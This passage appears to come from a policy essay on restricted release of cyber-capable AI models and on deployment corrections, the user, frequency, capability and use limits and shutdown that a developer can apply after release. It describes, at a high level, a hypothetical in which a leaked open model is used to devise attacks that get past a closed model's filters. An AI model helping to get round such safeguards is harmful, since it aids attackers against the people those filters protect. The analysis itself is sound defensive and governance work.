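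When Fable 5 went on general release in June, independent security researchers could use it for ordinary programming and writing but not for finding software flaws, the use that mattered most to them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes this exclusion. Ordinary users could not use Fable to look for flaws until version 5.1 appeared on 1 September, 147 days after Mythos Preview. At about the same time, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which according to Z.ai led a public test of finding such flaws. A restriction that lasts this long may send honest researchers to an open model without doing much to stop attackers, who can use the same one.

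Organisations outside the United States had a further disadvantage, because all 11 launch partners had their headquarters in the country. The second group was more international, and Anthropic promised to expand much further later. But an attack could come before access did, and a hospital in a country with no members could be running software that no partner had examined. During the delay, foreign security companies without the model also have to compete with American firms that have it.

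These harms are a better argument for admitting more defenders early than for a general release in April, which would also have helped attackers. In August, Anthropic described working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, where it would run in the background as it does in Claude Security. Hospitals and utilities could benefit from the model through a product they already use, without being vetted for access. Developers could design such tools before the first announcement, so that small organisations would not have to wait months for them.

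Defenders without access to restricted models can use open ones instead. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence which stops one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic quoted in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can put a new model to work in a day, so its success is weaker evidence for hospitals than for other technology companies.

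### Closing access again after release

Some dangers appear only after release, so a developer that opens access also needs a way to close it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident-response methods from cybersecurity and describes five kinds of correction that a developer can combine.

| Correction | What the developer does | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
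| User limits | Blocks certain users or serves only an approved list | The developer can identify the attackers or the trusted customers |
| Frequency limits | Caps the number of prompts, outputs, users or applications | The harm depends on scale, as with mass disinformation |
| Capability limits | Filters outputs, stops users from fine-tuning the model or reduces what it can do alone | One ability causes the danger |
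| Use limits | Bans high-stakes applications or cuts the model off from other software | The danger arises in a particular setting |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, powers it off or destroys it | Nothing narrower would work |

O'Brien and his co-authors divide the response into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. One of their hypothetical cases shows why preparation matters. A company raises the number of prompts that customers can send each hour, which makes automated agents built on its model practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that people are using these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except the safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, that it had already put on an approved list. It contacts other critical customers about backup systems, informs the authorities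 and identifies the attackers. Several months later it lifts the cap.

The company in this example could act quickly because it had a plan for the situation and a list of customers to exempt. Without the list, it would have had to choose between leaving the attackers connected and cutting off an ambulance service.

Shutdown does the most harm to honest users. It can break the products they built on the model and drive them to a competitor, and in some industries people could die. A developer may wait too long to shut down a dangerous model, especially if less careful rivals keep theirs available. O'Brien and colleagues suggest regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to counter this. Fallback systems also help. Fable 5 already sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and a developer could move all its customers to an older model in the same way in an emergency, as long as their products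 work acceptably with it.

Customers should know about these powers before they depend on the model. O'Brien and his co-authors recommend that developers get customers' agreement in advance that corrections may be applied. They also list a ban on redeployment until an independent reviewer approves it, which would prevent a company under commercial pressure from deciding alone that it had fixed the fault. A later summary, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, 2024), adds that governments could require developers to keep control over access and maintain response plans.

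The framework does not work for open weights, as the original paper acknowledges. Z.ai cannot cap how many prompts people send to their own copies of GLM-5.3. Open models can also weaken the safeguards on closed ones. In another of the paper's imaginary cases, a company's weights leak, and people use the leaked model to devise attacks that get past the filters on a more capable closed model. The closed model's developer then considers withdrawing it from the market. A developer that has reopened access should therefore retest its safeguards whenever a stronger open model appears, using that model to help design the test attacks.
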